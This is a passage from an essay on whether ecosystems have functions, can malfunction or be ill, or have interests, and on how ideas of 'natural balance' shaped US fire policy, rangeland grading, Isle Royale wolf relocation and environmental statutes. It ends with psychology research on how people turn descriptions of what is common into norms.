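The organisational account is an attempt to draw such a line from how a system works now instead of from its history. In the version that Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani applied to ecology in 2014, a part has a function if it is distinct and has its own effects, it helps to maintain the system's organisation, and that organisation helps to produce and maintain it. A heart qualifies because it keeps the body alive and the body keeps it alive. Defenders of the account think this mutual dependence supplies a norm, because a part that stops contributing undermines the conditions for its own existence.

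Their example from ecology is a bromeliad, a tropical plant that holds a pool of water at its base. Spiders living on the plant eat small insects and drop nitrogen into the pool. The nitrogen feeds the plant, which gives the spiders somewhere to live. Here it does seem natural to say that the spiders do something for the system and that the system would suffer if they stopped.

Morrow raises a problem about timing. People have introduced earthworms to parts of central North America that had none, and the worms can transform a forest by eating its leaf litter. While the forest is changing, the worms work against its organisation, so eating litter isn't yet a function. Once the forest has settled into a new state, eating litter becomes one, although the worms' behaviour hasn't changed.

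The melaleuca could change status in the same way. During the invasion it disrupts whatever organisation the marsh has, so on this account it might well be causing a malfunction. But if the trees formed a dense stand and the fires they promote kept killing their competitors, the trees and the fires would help to maintain each other, and spreading fire would have become a function of the trees. A crew that cut the stand down to bring back the marsh would then be causing the malfunction. Because the account defines malfunction relative to whichever organisation is in place, an ecologist who prefers the marsh needs some other basis for her preference.

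Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, defend a different account, which they first proposed in 2017. On their view, something has a function in an ecosystem if it makes the ecosystem more likely to persist than the alternatives that could also survive there would. Because this persistence-enhancing account depends on future persistence, it can cover species that have so far made no difference. In Samoa, for instance, many trees depend on fruit-eating bats and birds to spread their seeds. After cyclones and fires in the early 1990s, one species of flying fox declined by about 90% and another by less than 10%. Animals that had played a minor part in spreading seeds took over the role, and the forest could regrow. Dussault and Bouchard would say that these animals had a function even before the storms, because they made the forest better able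 to survive one.

The account also covers lightning and insects that hatch in a lake and feed predators on the shore. The organisational account has trouble with both, because the ecosystem doesn't maintain either. Morrow's main objection is that ecologists use functions to explain more than persistence. When sea otters became scarce on parts of the west coast of North America, urchins multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests. Ecologists explain this collapse by the roles of otters and urchins, though the urchins didn't help the forest last by eating kelp. They also assign functions to species on coral reefs that may be about to collapse.

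For the melaleuca, the answer depends on what is supposed to persist. The tree makes an open marsh less likely to persist, but it might make wetland vegetation of some kind more likely to persist if the trees are hard to dislodge.

| Account | Where a function comes from | Does it allow malfunction? | Verdict on the melaleuca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected effect | Past selection for the effect | Yes | Might break up coevolved pairs, but the wetland as a whole does not malfunction |
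| Causal role | Help in explaining whatever the investigator has chosen | No | Has a function in fire, and causes no malfunction |
| Organisational | Mutual dependence of part and whole | Yes | Causes a malfunction if the marsh maintains itself, but may later gain functions |
| Persistence-enhancing | Contribution to the ecosystem's chances of lasting | Disputed | Depends on whether a wooded wetland is still the same ecosystem |

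### Testing Lean's argument

Lean concludes from cases like these that invasive species don't make large ecosystems malfunction in the way that an infection makes a body malfunction. A part can malfunction only if it has a function that it keeps even when it isn't performing it, since otherwise "function" only describes what is happening. The theories that might provide such functions require ecosystems to have lineages, an identity that lasts through change, or an organisation that maintains itself. Lean argues that large ecosystems generally have none of these. The case for controlling invasive species therefore has to rest on something else, which he thinks is biodiversity.

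His premise about lineages is hard to dispute for anything larger than a few species. Suppose each species has an 80% chance of establishing itself at a new site, independently of the others. Both members of a pair would succeed 64% of the time, but all the members of a community of twenty would succeed only about 1% of the time. Species that can't live apart, like the orchid and its moth, are an exception. But in most ecological networks, dependence is mainly one-sided. A tree may need a pollinator that could manage without it, and selection then acts on the tree, not on the two together.

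Justin Garson's generalised selected-effects theory allows functions to come from differences in how long things last as well as in how much they reproduce. On its own, this would give functions to hard pebbles on a beach, because they outlast soft ones. Garson therefore also requires the things to form a population whose members affect one another's access to resources. Dussault and Bouchard, who are sympathetic to the idea of selection among ecosystems, doubt that ecosystems usually meet this condition. When flowering plants displaced older kinds of vegetation, for example, the change may have happened one species at a time, without whole ecosystems ever competing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet given a concrete example of neighbouring ecosystems, or parts of an ecosystem, competing as units.

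Dussault (2026) argues in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* that Garson's theory has another awkward consequence, which is that on any principled reading it lets organisms acquire functions by competing with other species. The melaleuca could then gain the function of promoting fire just by burning out its rivals. Dussault suggests restricting the theory to cases of "selection for service". This would presumably exclude the melaleuca's fires, but it would also exclude any ecosystem whose species are there only because they outcompeted others.

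Lean's premise about identity targets the persistence account. Suppose an ecologist thinks salty soil helps a dry eucalypt forest persist. To check, she has to compare it with a similar forest on less salty soil and know whether the forest standing there in fifty years is still the same one. The government of New South Wales distinguishes ten kinds of these forests, including one dominated by spotted gum and another by box gum, and a closer look would show differences within each kind. By contrast, a cardiologist can compare her patient's heart with millions of others.

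In 2017 Dussault and Bouchard accepted that this was a problem. They suggested that many overlapping ecosystems exist in the same place, each real if picking it out is useful to someone. This makes persistence easier to define but doesn't give an objective standard. The melaleuca would be destroying some ecosystems in the Everglades while preserving others, and a manager would have to choose one before she could say whether the tree was doing harm. Odenbaugh has pointed to watersheds as ecosystems with real physical boundaries. But a watershed stays the same watershed whatever grows in it, so we can't use its boundary to show that a tree doesn't belong.

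The premise about self-maintenance is less secure. Lean says that ecosystems are rarely closed and that the organisational account depends on the older ecology of equilibrium. But defenders of the account count a system as closed when its parts depend on one another, so an animal is closed even though it takes in food and gives off heat. Plants, the animals that eat them, and the decomposers that return nutrients to the soil also depend on one another, and can continue to do so as individual species come and go. On this description, many large ecosystems may well maintain themselves.

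But a stand of melaleucas would also fit the description, since it has plants, things that eat them and things that rot them down. To count the tree as a cause of malfunction, the ecologist needs a narrower description that mentions the particular plants and animals of the marsh. Lean's evidence that species constantly turn over counts much more strongly against the claim that this narrower organisation maintains itself. A defender of the organisational account can therefore include large ecosystems or adopt a standard strict enough to count the tree as a cause of malfunction, but would need good field evidence to do both.

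Lean also doubts that persistence-enhancing functions would be normative even if ecologists could identify them. Dussault and Bouchard give three replies. First, other philosophers have tried to find norms in similar theories, and their methods might carry over. Second, ecologists don't usually say that species malfunction. Third, Garson himself accepts that some functions carry no norm. Only the first reply could help show what a marsh ought to do. The other two are reasonable defences of the account as a description of ecology, but they don't support the claim that functions are normative.

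### Can an ecosystem be ill?

An ecosystem might be unhealthy even if none of its species is malfunctioning. Morrow thinks judgments about ecosystem health are normative and come partly from human preferences, though she allows that others may see health as a property of the ecosystem itself. J. Baird Callicott does so in a 1995 article that Lean quotes, describing ecosystems as "nested sets of linked process-functions" and calling health "an objective condition of ecosystems".

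Callicott is right that the processes are objective. When fertiliser runs into a lake, algae multiply, bacteria use up the oxygen as they decompose the algae, and fish die, whether or not anybody minds. But calling the lake ill implies that its earlier state was the right one, and measuring the oxygen doesn't establish that. Some lakes become rich in nutrients naturally because they lie in fertile soil. A realist about ecosystem health has to say whether those lakes are ill too, and give a reason that doesn't depend on a preference for fish.

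Some defenders of the organisational account think an ecosystem is ill when a malfunction threatens its ability to maintain itself. By this standard, foreign species don't automatically make an ecosystem ill. In New Zealand, for instance, introduced bumblebees pollinate at least 53 species of native plants. Redonda, a small Caribbean island, is a more worrying case. Introduced goats and black rats destroyed nearly all its trees and most of its ground cover. After a restoration programme began in 2017, the vegetation quickly grew back.

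Redonda is a very persuasive example of a sick ecosystem, but its barren state may have been stable. People may have brought the goats and rats as early as the late 1500s. If so, the barren island lasted for about four centuries, and it was not obviously failing to maintain itself, though it may have been a poor place for lizards and trees. Unless the vegetation was still declining when the restorers arrived, they needed a reason other than self-maintenance to prefer the green island.

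In his own summary of his essay, Drake argues that ecosystems can malfunction, but only once people have adopted them for a purpose. People's purposes therefore set the standard. If a town relies on a wetland to filter its water and the wetland stops filtering, it has malfunctioned, because the town selected it for that effect. Drake, who describes himself as an environmentalist, thinks people make better arguments when they are open about whose needs are at stake.

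This is the simplest way to make sense of reports that a forest or reef is "breaking down". It also means that the same wetland can malfunction for a town and work perfectly for a duck hunter. Drake goes a little too far, though, when he says that the purposes must be human. A beaver builds a dam to hold back water, and if the dam leaks, it has failed by a standard that has nothing to do with people. But that standard comes from the beaver, or from the selection that shaped beavers, not from the stream.

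### Interests and by-products

Some environmental ethicists believe that an ecosystem has a stake in what happens to it. Many of them start from biocentrism, the view that every living thing has a good of its own because it pursues ends, even if it feels nothing. A common example is a plant turning towards the light. Lawrence Johnson argued in 1991 that ecosystems also have morally significant interests, and that these are more than the sum of their members' interests.

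The best-known reply is Harley Cahen's 1988 article *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems*. Cahen was willing to suppose that a plant's goals give it interests, but he distinguished a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do, and held that by-products don't give rise to interests. The biologist George Williams had drawn a similar distinction with deer. A herd may be fast only because each deer in it inherited its speed from ancestors that escaped predators, in which case the herd's speed is a by-product. Cahen argued that an ecosystem's tendency to recover from disturbance is also a by-product, unless selection has acted on whole communities, which mainstream biology gave little reason to believe.

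Cahen's argument also applies to the birches that filled the gaps in the Connecticut woodland, but it has two weak points. Better evidence of selection among communities would undermine it, and it assumes that an ecosystem could have acquired goals only through selection. Organisational theorists reject that assumption, so they would have to explain why mutual dependence is more than a by-product that happens to sustain itself.

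In a 2014 article, Katie McShane questions the contrast between organisms and ecosystems that such arguments rely on, drawing on research into the units of selection and the microbes that live in human bodies. A person depends on vast numbers of bacteria with their own ancestry and reproductive interests, and so looks rather like a community. If such a community can have a welfare, we can't conclude that a marsh lacks one just because it is a community. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that marshes have a welfare, because a human body is far more tightly integrated than a marsh and people can also suffer.

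A living thing may also have health without having welfare, a possibility Dussault took up in a 2018 article on living things that can't feel. Someone could accept that a plant is healthy or diseased and still doubt that anything is good or bad for it in a way that matters morally. An argument that ecosystems are literally healthy would therefore not settle whether they have moral standing.

Jonathan Newman opposes the stronger claim that ecosystems have duty-grounding intrinsic value, a value of their own that would oblige people to protect them. In an earlier article, he and Robert Garcia asked whether it is possible to care for ecosystems, given the doubts about what they are. The difficulty resembles Lean's problem about identity. If a valley contains many overlapping ecosystems, and a flood helps some and destroys others, a manager with a duty to protect each for its own sake would have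 to do incompatible things.

### Would machines have interests too?

If functions or goals were enough to give something interests, many other things would have interests too. Few people think they owe anything to a thermostat, but Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that thermostats are arguably goal-directed, that the water cycle might well be, and that if so, it is appropriate to ascribe functions to their parts.

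John Basl and Ronald Sandler accepted a version of this consequence in 2013. They argued that if a history of selection gives a plant a good of its own, then ordinary artefacts have one too, because people select their parts for what those parts do. In *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?*, Parisa Moosavi assumes instead that traditional artefacts have no good of their own. She argues that intelligent machines have none either, and that their ability to improve their performance through machine learning gives no reason to think they will acquire one.

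Comparing ecosystems with machines raises a problem for the view that functions give ecosystems moral standing. On a broad selected-effect account, a thermostat has functions it can fail to perform and a large marsh does not, so the thermostat has the better claim to interests. The organisational account favours the marsh, because a marsh helps to produce and maintain its own parts and a thermostat doesn't. But anyone who relies on that account still has to explain why self-maintenance matters morally, and it isn't enough to say that organisms maintain themselves and people care about organisms.

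To argue that the Everglades marsh has interests, a defender would first need to identify an organisation that belongs to the marsh and not to a stand of melaleucas. She would then need evidence that some species are there because of what they do for that organisation, not merely because they are good at living in wet ground. Finally, she would need a moral argument that covers the marsh without also covering the malaria parasite, or accept that the parasite has a claim too, though a weak one.

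A sceptic who follows Cahen would need to show that nothing in the marsh happens for the sake of the marsh. The absence of selection on whole marshes is good evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive unless selection is the only source of such goals. To show that people have no duties to the marsh, a sceptic would also have to answer arguments that don't depend on function, such as an appeal to its beauty. And the birds and alligators that live there may have interests even if the marsh has none.

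## What happens when an inferred balance becomes a legal or management target?

Agencies and legislatures in the United States have acted on ideas of natural balance, although philosophers haven't settled whether an ecosystem can fail. They have graded pasture by how much its plants differed from climax vegetation, moved wolves to an island to restore a "proper" relationship with its moose, and written balance into laws on rivers and wild horses. Rangeland grading is the clearest case of a spurious target causing trouble, because it predicted recoveries that often didn't happen. Keeping fire out of forests did more damage, but timber, money and fear of another disaster explain more of that policy than ecological theory does.

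### Keeping fire out of the forest

Before 1900, frequent low fires kept many American pine forests open and grassy. Timber owners in northern California wanted to keep setting these fires, as Native Americans had done for centuries, but the U.S. Forest Service opposed them. Climax theory gave foresters one reason to regard the open forests as unfinished. Arno (*Slow Awakening*, 2017) thinks the theory appealed to foresters because it implied that a forest without fire would grow denser and yield more timber. Clements himself was less strict, and in 1910 he recommended controlled fire for managing some lodgepole pine forests.

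The Forest Service had other reasons to suppress fires, and the most important ones predate Clements's main book on succession, published in 1916. In August 1910, fires burned about 3 million acres in the northern Rockies. More than 90 people died, 78 of them firefighters, and Congress doubled the agency's budget the following year, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*.

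The strictest policy dates from 7 May 1935, when the head of the Forest Service ordered crews to attack every fire in dangerous weather and aim to control it by 10 a.m. the next day. *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (Loveridge, 1944), by an assistant chief of the agency, includes the order and the eleven points behind it. According to these points, trees with little value now might be valuable later, forests protect water supplies, fires in poor country spread to better country, and one large fire often costs more to fight than many small ones. None of the points mentions climax or succession.

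Foresters also had evidence from a trial in the Southwest, where crews began attacking all fires promptly in 1926. The average area burned fell from 18,146 acres a year in the previous five years to 6,290 in the next five, and costs fell slightly. This was good evidence that prompt attack worked in the short run, but five years was too short to show what would happen as fuel built up.

Climax theory therefore probably did more to make the policy respectable than to create it. The agency's own studies of scarred trees had confirmed that California's pine forests used to burn often. Its leaders replied that fires killed seedlings and kept the forest from producing as much timber as it could. They were judging the forest by the commercial standard of a European plantation, which doesn't require a belief in natural balance.

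Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, studied fire scars in tree rings from 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899, a fire large enough to scar trees at a tenth of the sites typically came every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. After 1899 there was no significant fire for 78 years. Since 1995, fires have killed the forest on 25% of the 240,000-hectare landscape. One fire in 2011 accounted for 43,500 hectares of this. Earlier patches of such severe fire were generally smaller than 300 hectares.

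These dates also limit how much anyone can blame on the Forest Service or Clements. The large fires stopped in 1899, six years before the agency existed. Besides suppression, Wion and colleagues blame livestock, which ate the grass that carried the fires, and the loss of Indigenous burning. They attribute the recent severe fires to both the fuel and a warming climate.

The average fire nationwide has grown at least sixfold since the 1970s, according to *Locating Forest Management Units Using Remote Sensing and Geostatistical Tools* (2020). But *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (2025) reports that fires in 2020, a record year by modern standards, burned only 6% of the sites in a continental network of fire-scarred trees, which equals the historical average and is far below the 29% burned in 1748. Many forests do now burn more severely than in the past, but this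 varies by region. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) cites studies that found more severe fire in the southern Rockies but no such trend in the northern Rockies or Yosemite.

The Forest Service changed its fire policy slowly. It approved deliberate burning in the South in 1943, after research had shown that longleaf pine needs fire. In August 1972 a lightning fire in an Idaho wilderness burned less than a quarter of an acre and went out on its own after four days. Smith (2014) writes in *From Research to Policy* that most of the agency still thought it heretical to let a fire burn. In the late 1970s the agency adopted a national policy of managing fire as part of the forest.

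The Forest Service has now partly reversed that policy. In April 2026 its head ordered full suppression of "every unplanned ignition" on its land. In his letter, the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), he also calls fire "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes" and keeps deliberate burning in the areas at highest risk. He justifies suppression by safety and cost, so an agency can evidently adopt full suppression without believing in an undisturbed climax. By August the West was having its worst fire season in years, according to The Nevada Independent's *The Trump admin upended how we fight fire* (2026). One season can't show whether full suppression is a mistake, because its effect on fuel takes decades to appear.

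### Grading pasture by its distance from climax

Rangeland managers relied on Clements much more directly. US agencies turned his theory into a system for classifying land, and by the 1950s most of the profession accepted it. The system assumes that ungrazed land settles at its climax, which counts as "excellent" condition. Grazing pushes the vegetation back along a single scale towards "poor", drought acts like extra grazing, and succession moves the vegetation forward again. Under this system, a rancher can therefore hold the land at any point on the scale by keeping the right number of animals.

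If this were correct, poor land would recover once the livestock left. *Opportunistic management for rangelands not at equilibrium* (Westoby, Walker and Noy-Meir, 1989) collected cases where it had not. Desert shrublands and grasslands often didn't change after the animals had gone, or changed in a direction the system didn't predict. In places with strongly seasonal rain, grazing had typically replaced perennial grasses with annual ones, and the perennials often did not return.

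Westoby and colleagues gave five reasons why this happens. Some plants establish themselves only after a rare event, such as an unusual run of wet years. A herd that barely affects an abundant plant may eat a scarce one faster than it can regrow. Established plants can shade out the seedlings of their rivals. Grass promotes fires that kill young shrubs, but once shrubs have taken over, the land may seldom burn. Eroded soil may not return soon enough to matter to a rancher. They thought the old system should work well enough where none of these processes is important.

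They proposed an alternative, the state-and-transition model, which lists the kinds of vegetation a piece of land can have and the events that turn one into another. One of their examples is heavy clay soil in southern Australia, where a shrub called saltbush often dominates. If sheep strip all its leaves, the adult plants die. New seedlings can restore the saltbush if they get enough rain and escape heavy grazing for three to five years. If the seedlings die and no seed remains in the soil, grasses and short-lived plants persist until saltbush seed arrives from elsewhere.

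The two lasting states are equally good for raising sheep, so Westoby and colleagues saw no need to encourage or resist a change between them. On another soil type, however, wind can strip away the topsoil once the shrubs are gone and leave bare clay, so there they advised preventing the change if possible. Land in both places would presumably have lost points under a score based only on distance from climax.

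Their advice still depends on somebody's purpose, since a conservationist might prefer the saltbush even where sheep do just as well without it. But the model makes it easy to see where the purpose enters, because the catalogue lists what can happen and the rancher or conservationist then decides which changes are worth preventing. US land agencies have since adopted models of this kind to describe rangeland.

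### Wolves and moose on Isle Royale

Isle Royale is an island national park in Lake Superior. Moose arrived early in the twentieth century, and wolves crossed the ice from Canada in the late 1940s. Researchers have counted both in most winters since 1958. According to the Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview of the Study*, the numbers changed little during the first few years, and ecologists concluded that the animals were in some kind of balance. By 1969, however, the number of moose had doubled.

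The counts below come from the National Wildlife Federation's *Watching Wolves On a Wild Ride*, Michigan Public's *Wolf population on Isle Royale drops to 3* (2015), a 2025 report by Michigan Public, and Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026).

| Winter | Wolves | Moose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 22 | 575 |
| 1970 | 20 | 1,430 |
| 2015 | 3 | 1,250 |
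| 2024 | 30 | 840 |
| 2026 | 37 | 524 |

This record doesn't show balance in the sense of steady numbers. Between the years in the table, wolves reached 50 in 1980, and moose fell from nearly 2,400 in 1996 to 385 in 2007. For a time the two species seemed to follow a regular cycle, with wolves peaking about ten years after moose. Then a canine virus that people accidentally brought to the island helped cut the wolves from 50 to 14 in two years. Balance might instead mean that both species persist within wide limits, but by 2018 even that was in doubt, because the only wolves left were a father and daughter who were also half-siblings.

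In June 2018 the National Park Service (2018) announced that it would bring in 20 to 30 wolves to obtain "a proper predator-prey dynamic" and "fulfill the function of the apex predator". It described 20 to 30 as the historical average. That average is correct, but it summarizes about six decades in which the count ranged from 2 to 50. A 1900 baseline would make the target no wolves and no moose.

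There were better arguments for and against moving wolves to the island. The National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* (2025) sets out the options. Without wolves, moose would probably have multiplied, damaged the forest and perhaps starved in large numbers. New wolves were unlikely to arrive on their own, because climate change had made ice bridges rarer. However, leaving the island alone would have interfered least with a wilderness, whereas moving wolves required radio collars and mechanised transport. An opponent could add that small island populations sometimes die out. But people had contributed to this decline through the virus and the warming climate, so it is hard to call the wolves' disappearance purely natural.

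The Park Service moved 19 wolves in 2018 and 2019. Whether this worked depends on what it was for. Wolves are breeding in three packs and killed about 24% of the moose in the year before the 2026 count, so predation has returned. But the Park Service also expected the wolves to make moose numbers fluctuate less, and moose have fallen by about three-quarters since 2019. In 2026 the winter survey found no calves for the first time in 68 years. Young balsam firs, which moose eat in winter, grew only 2.7 centimetres in the latest year, compared with about 20 when few moose are browsing them. The forest may still recover, but the number of wolves doesn't measure that.

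### Balance in statutes

Congress wrote much of American environmental law in the 1960s and 1970s, when the idea of natural equilibrium was still influential. Section 316(a) of the Clean Water Act of 1972 covers factories and power stations that discharge warm water. An operator can get a looser temperature limit by showing that the usual one is stricter than necessary to protect "a balanced, indigenous population of shellfish, fish, and wildlife", though the Act doesn't define "balanced".

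The Environmental Protection Agency's regulations define a balanced community as one that typically is diverse, can sustain itself through the seasons, contains the necessary food-chain species, and isn't dominated by species that tolerate pollution. It may include introduced species and species that are present because of large, irreversible changes in the environment, but not species that are present because of a looser limit under section 316(a). A power station therefore can't heat a river and then cite the warm-water fish that move in as evidence of balance.

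The wild horse law of 1971 requires managers to maintain a "thriving natural ecological balance" on public land. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages most of the horses, sets a target number for each area and can remove horses above that number. In *Dahl v. Clark* (1984), a Nevada rancher wanted horse numbers cut to their 1971 level. The federal court held that the law did not require this, and that the test was whether the number would achieve a thriving balance. In 1989 the Interior Department's appeals board defined the right number as the optimum number of horses that achieves this balance and avoids deterioration of the range.

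That definition is partly circular, and in practice managers apply it mostly by looking for "deterioration", which they can measure through bare soil and overgrazed plants. But the number of horses the land can support also depends on how much forage managers reserve for privately owned cattle, and a survey of the grass can't determine how much that should be.

Legal scholars began to question such language as ecologists moved away from the idea of equilibrium. *Beyond the Balance of Nature* (Wiener, 1996) introduced a Duke University conference on how the law should respond. Wiener notes that section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act also uses the phrase "balanced, indigenous population", and that a Florida law forbids phosphorus levels that cause "an imbalance in the natural populations" of the Everglades. He argues that the law can't require a balance of plants and animals because the term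 is meaningless when populations, landscapes and climates are always changing.

This criticism is convincing if "balance" is supposed to name a condition that nature prescribes, but less convincing against the rules that agencies apply. Inspectors can check whether pollution-tolerant species dominate a river, and Florida eventually set a phosphorus limit of 10 parts per billion for the Everglades. These rules have a definite meaning, but officials chose it, and the word "natural" can make their choice look like a discovery.

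### Choosing a baseline from the past

Under the European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000, biologists compare rivers and lakes with reference conditions, meaning what they would expect in water of the same type with little or no human disturbance. They estimate these conditions from relatively undisturbed sites, from models or, failing those, from expert judgment. If a stretch of river has 15 kinds of insect and the reference has 20, a simple score would be 0.75. Water with "good" ecological status can differ only slightly from the reference. The directive set a deadline of 2015 for reaching good status, with extensions generally running to 2027.

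The reference is a factual estimate, but bringing rivers close to it is a political decision. The directive makes this fairly clear by allowing a different standard for heavily modified waters, such as harbours, where restoring natural conditions would significantly harm shipping or flood protection.

Forest managers often use the historical range of variability, the limits within which something varied over a chosen period. For the Jemez Mountains, this could include the intervals between fires and the size of severely burned patches. Unlike a climax, such a range includes disturbance as a normal part of the forest. But it still depends on the period chosen. In the four centuries before 1900, Indigenous people as well as lightning started fires, so the "historical" forest was partly the result of their choices.

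In a 1998 research proposal, *Implications of Disequilibrium Ecology for Environmental Ethics and Policy*, Partridge describes what might follow if ecosystems are in constant, aimless change. People who want to restore a wilderness would have no baseline, and so no answer to the question "restore to what condition?" But this follows only if the baseline has to come from nature. People can also choose a past condition as the baseline and give their reasons.

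The reasons for restoring open forest and frequent low-severity fires are fairly strong in the Jemez Mountains. Tree rings show that this combination lasted there for centuries, so managers have better evidence that it can work than they would have for a newly invented landscape. Wion and colleagues favour restoring low-severity fire. They also describe the damage from severe fires, including floods, debris flows, polluted water and the loss of places that matter to local people. They project that only half of the present dry-conifer forest will remain by 2055 if severe fires continue at the recent rate.

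A warmer climate may make the old forest impossible to restore in some places. A manager who wanted the forest mainly to protect the water supply could then look for other vegetation that holds the soil. Someone who prefers the new shrubland could also dispute the plan's costs or priorities. That would be much harder if the manager had only announced that the mountains are supposed to be covered in pine.

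## Do people and language models turn descriptions into norms?

People don't seem to need a reward formula to turn a description into a norm. The officials who graded pasture by its distance from climax had none. In experiments, adults say that animals ought to have the features most of them have, partly because they assume that common features are useful. They say so less strongly when they learn that the pattern is an accident. Language models also give answers that lean towards an ideal, but in the most informative test they did so only when the prompt supplied the ideal. It is hard to tell whether a model would invent a norm for a forest, because its training text already describes some forests as healthy and others as degraded.

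### What people mean by "normal"

"Normal" can mean common or acceptable. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether people distinguish these meanings. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
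| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Computer crashes a month | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about seven expected by chance. Books and late doctors were among the exceptions. The effect was much weaker when Bear and Knobe asked a new group whether particular amounts were large or small. People began to call an amount of television large at 3.8 hours, just below the average.

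In another experiment, 302 people saw 100 pictures of an imaginary hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each. Every picture came with a grade for how well that stagnar hunted, and the best length varied at random between participants. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and others to show an average one. The best length influenced the "normal" stagnar at least as much as the true average did. The "average" stagnar was not shifted towards the best length, so people had not simply misremembered the lengths.

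These participants got their ideal from the grades rather than inventing it. They inferred what is normal from a norm, the reverse of the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about. Their inference still matters for descriptions of nature. An ecologist who writes that a valley is normally forested may mean only that it usually is, but a reader may conclude that forest is also how the valley should be.

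### From what is common to what is right

Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) tested whether people move from "is" to "ought". They told children and adults about two imaginary groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as the music they listened to. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it. Children also disapproved less when the researchers described what individuals did rather than what the group did. Cecilia Heyes's review *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that children explained their disapproval with phrases such as "that's not allowed".

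The children's inference is somewhat reasonable, because human groups do have customs and rules, and hearing that Hibbles listen to one kind of music is some evidence of a custom. The review also cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries, where people who rated a questionable behaviour as more common also tended to rate it as more justifiable. That correlation is weaker evidence, since people may assume that others share their opinions.

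Animals are a better test because spots and stripes are not customs. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts*, showed 97 adults four invented species and told them which features were common. When most "virdexes" had very many spots, participants agreed that virdexes ought to have very many and disagreed that they ought to have very few. About 45% explained a common feature by its use, such as camouflage. Participants' religious beliefs and understanding of evolution made no detectable difference.

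"Ought" can express a prediction, as in "the train ought to be here by now". So Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo added other wordings in a second experiment with 197 adults. Answers about what an animal ought to have were closest to answers about what would be best for it. Few participants agreed that an animal without the common feature had done something wrong.

The second experiment also varied the history behind the pattern. Half the participants learned that the animals lived in their natural habitat, undisturbed by people. The other half learned that the animals had grown up in captivity and that the pattern came from a temporary accident, such as a broken egg incubator. In the natural version, 78% of explanations mentioned a function, compared with 11% in the accidental one. Participants also agreed more strongly in the natural version that the animals ought to have the common feature. Statistically,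 the functional explanations accounted for part of this difference in agreement.

This reasoning has some support for a single species, because natural selection often makes useful features common, and camouflage may well be good for a virdex. It would fail for a forest, whose mixture of trees is mostly a by-product. But many people would also describe a wilderness as "living undisturbed by people", and in these experiments that description encouraged participants to look for a function. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo asked about animals, not ecosystems, so it is only a guess that people reason about forests in the same way.

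Children who think of an ideal animal as typical do not always disapprove of the others. In *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025) concluded that what American children hear from the people around them helps to sustain their idealised pictures of animals, but the children in their second study did not explicitly disapprove of animals that did not match the ideal. This fits the idea that the children who disapproved of odd Hibbles were thinking about social rules.

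### Purposes that appear under time pressure

If a belief in functions leads people to norms, it matters how readily they see functions in nature. In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge explanations of natural phenomena. Students who had to answer quickly accepted more explanations that appealed to a purpose, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. They did not make significantly more mistakes on control items such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", so carelessness alone does not explain the result.

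Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston then repeated the test with professionals in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2012). The participants were 80 scientists at research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, according to Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default*. They too accepted more purpose-based explanations when they had to hurry. A British Psychological Society summary reports that humanities academics did the same. Both groups accepted fewer such explanations than college students did, but the scientists accepted no fewer than the humanities academics.

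Kelemen and colleagues infer that people explain nature in terms of purposes by default, and that education suppresses this tendency without removing it. But trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, so a hurried reader might check only those two facts and overlook the words "so that". People can also accept that oxygen has a purpose without believing that trees ought to produce it, although Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo's results suggest that the first belief makes the second more likely.

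Corinne Zimmerman and Kim Cuddington reported in 2007 that undergraduates also commonly held the broader belief that there is a "balance of nature", though their definitions of it were often vague or circular. Few of those students can have watched a forest long enough to form the belief themselves, so most probably learned it from other people, along with the phrase.

### How retelling can turn advice into a rule

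Norms can also emerge as people pass on a description. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants that an action was unsafe for Glerks, for instance that purple berries would poison them. Each participant then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next group read only what the previous group had written, then wrote their own versions. This continued for four generations, with 90 people per generation in each of five scenarios.

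The original text contained no rule or punishment, but later summaries more often included "don't eat the purple berries" without a reason. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that the berries were forbidden rose from 3.5 among people who had read only the original text to 4.3 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for eating them rose from 3.2 to 3.8.

The original text contained an evaluation, since "unsafe" is a reason to avoid something. So the experiment shows how advice becomes a rule, not how a bare fact becomes one. Something similar could happen to land that surveyors graded "poor". A rancher who reads the grade in an old survey may never learn that it measured distance from a theoretical climax.

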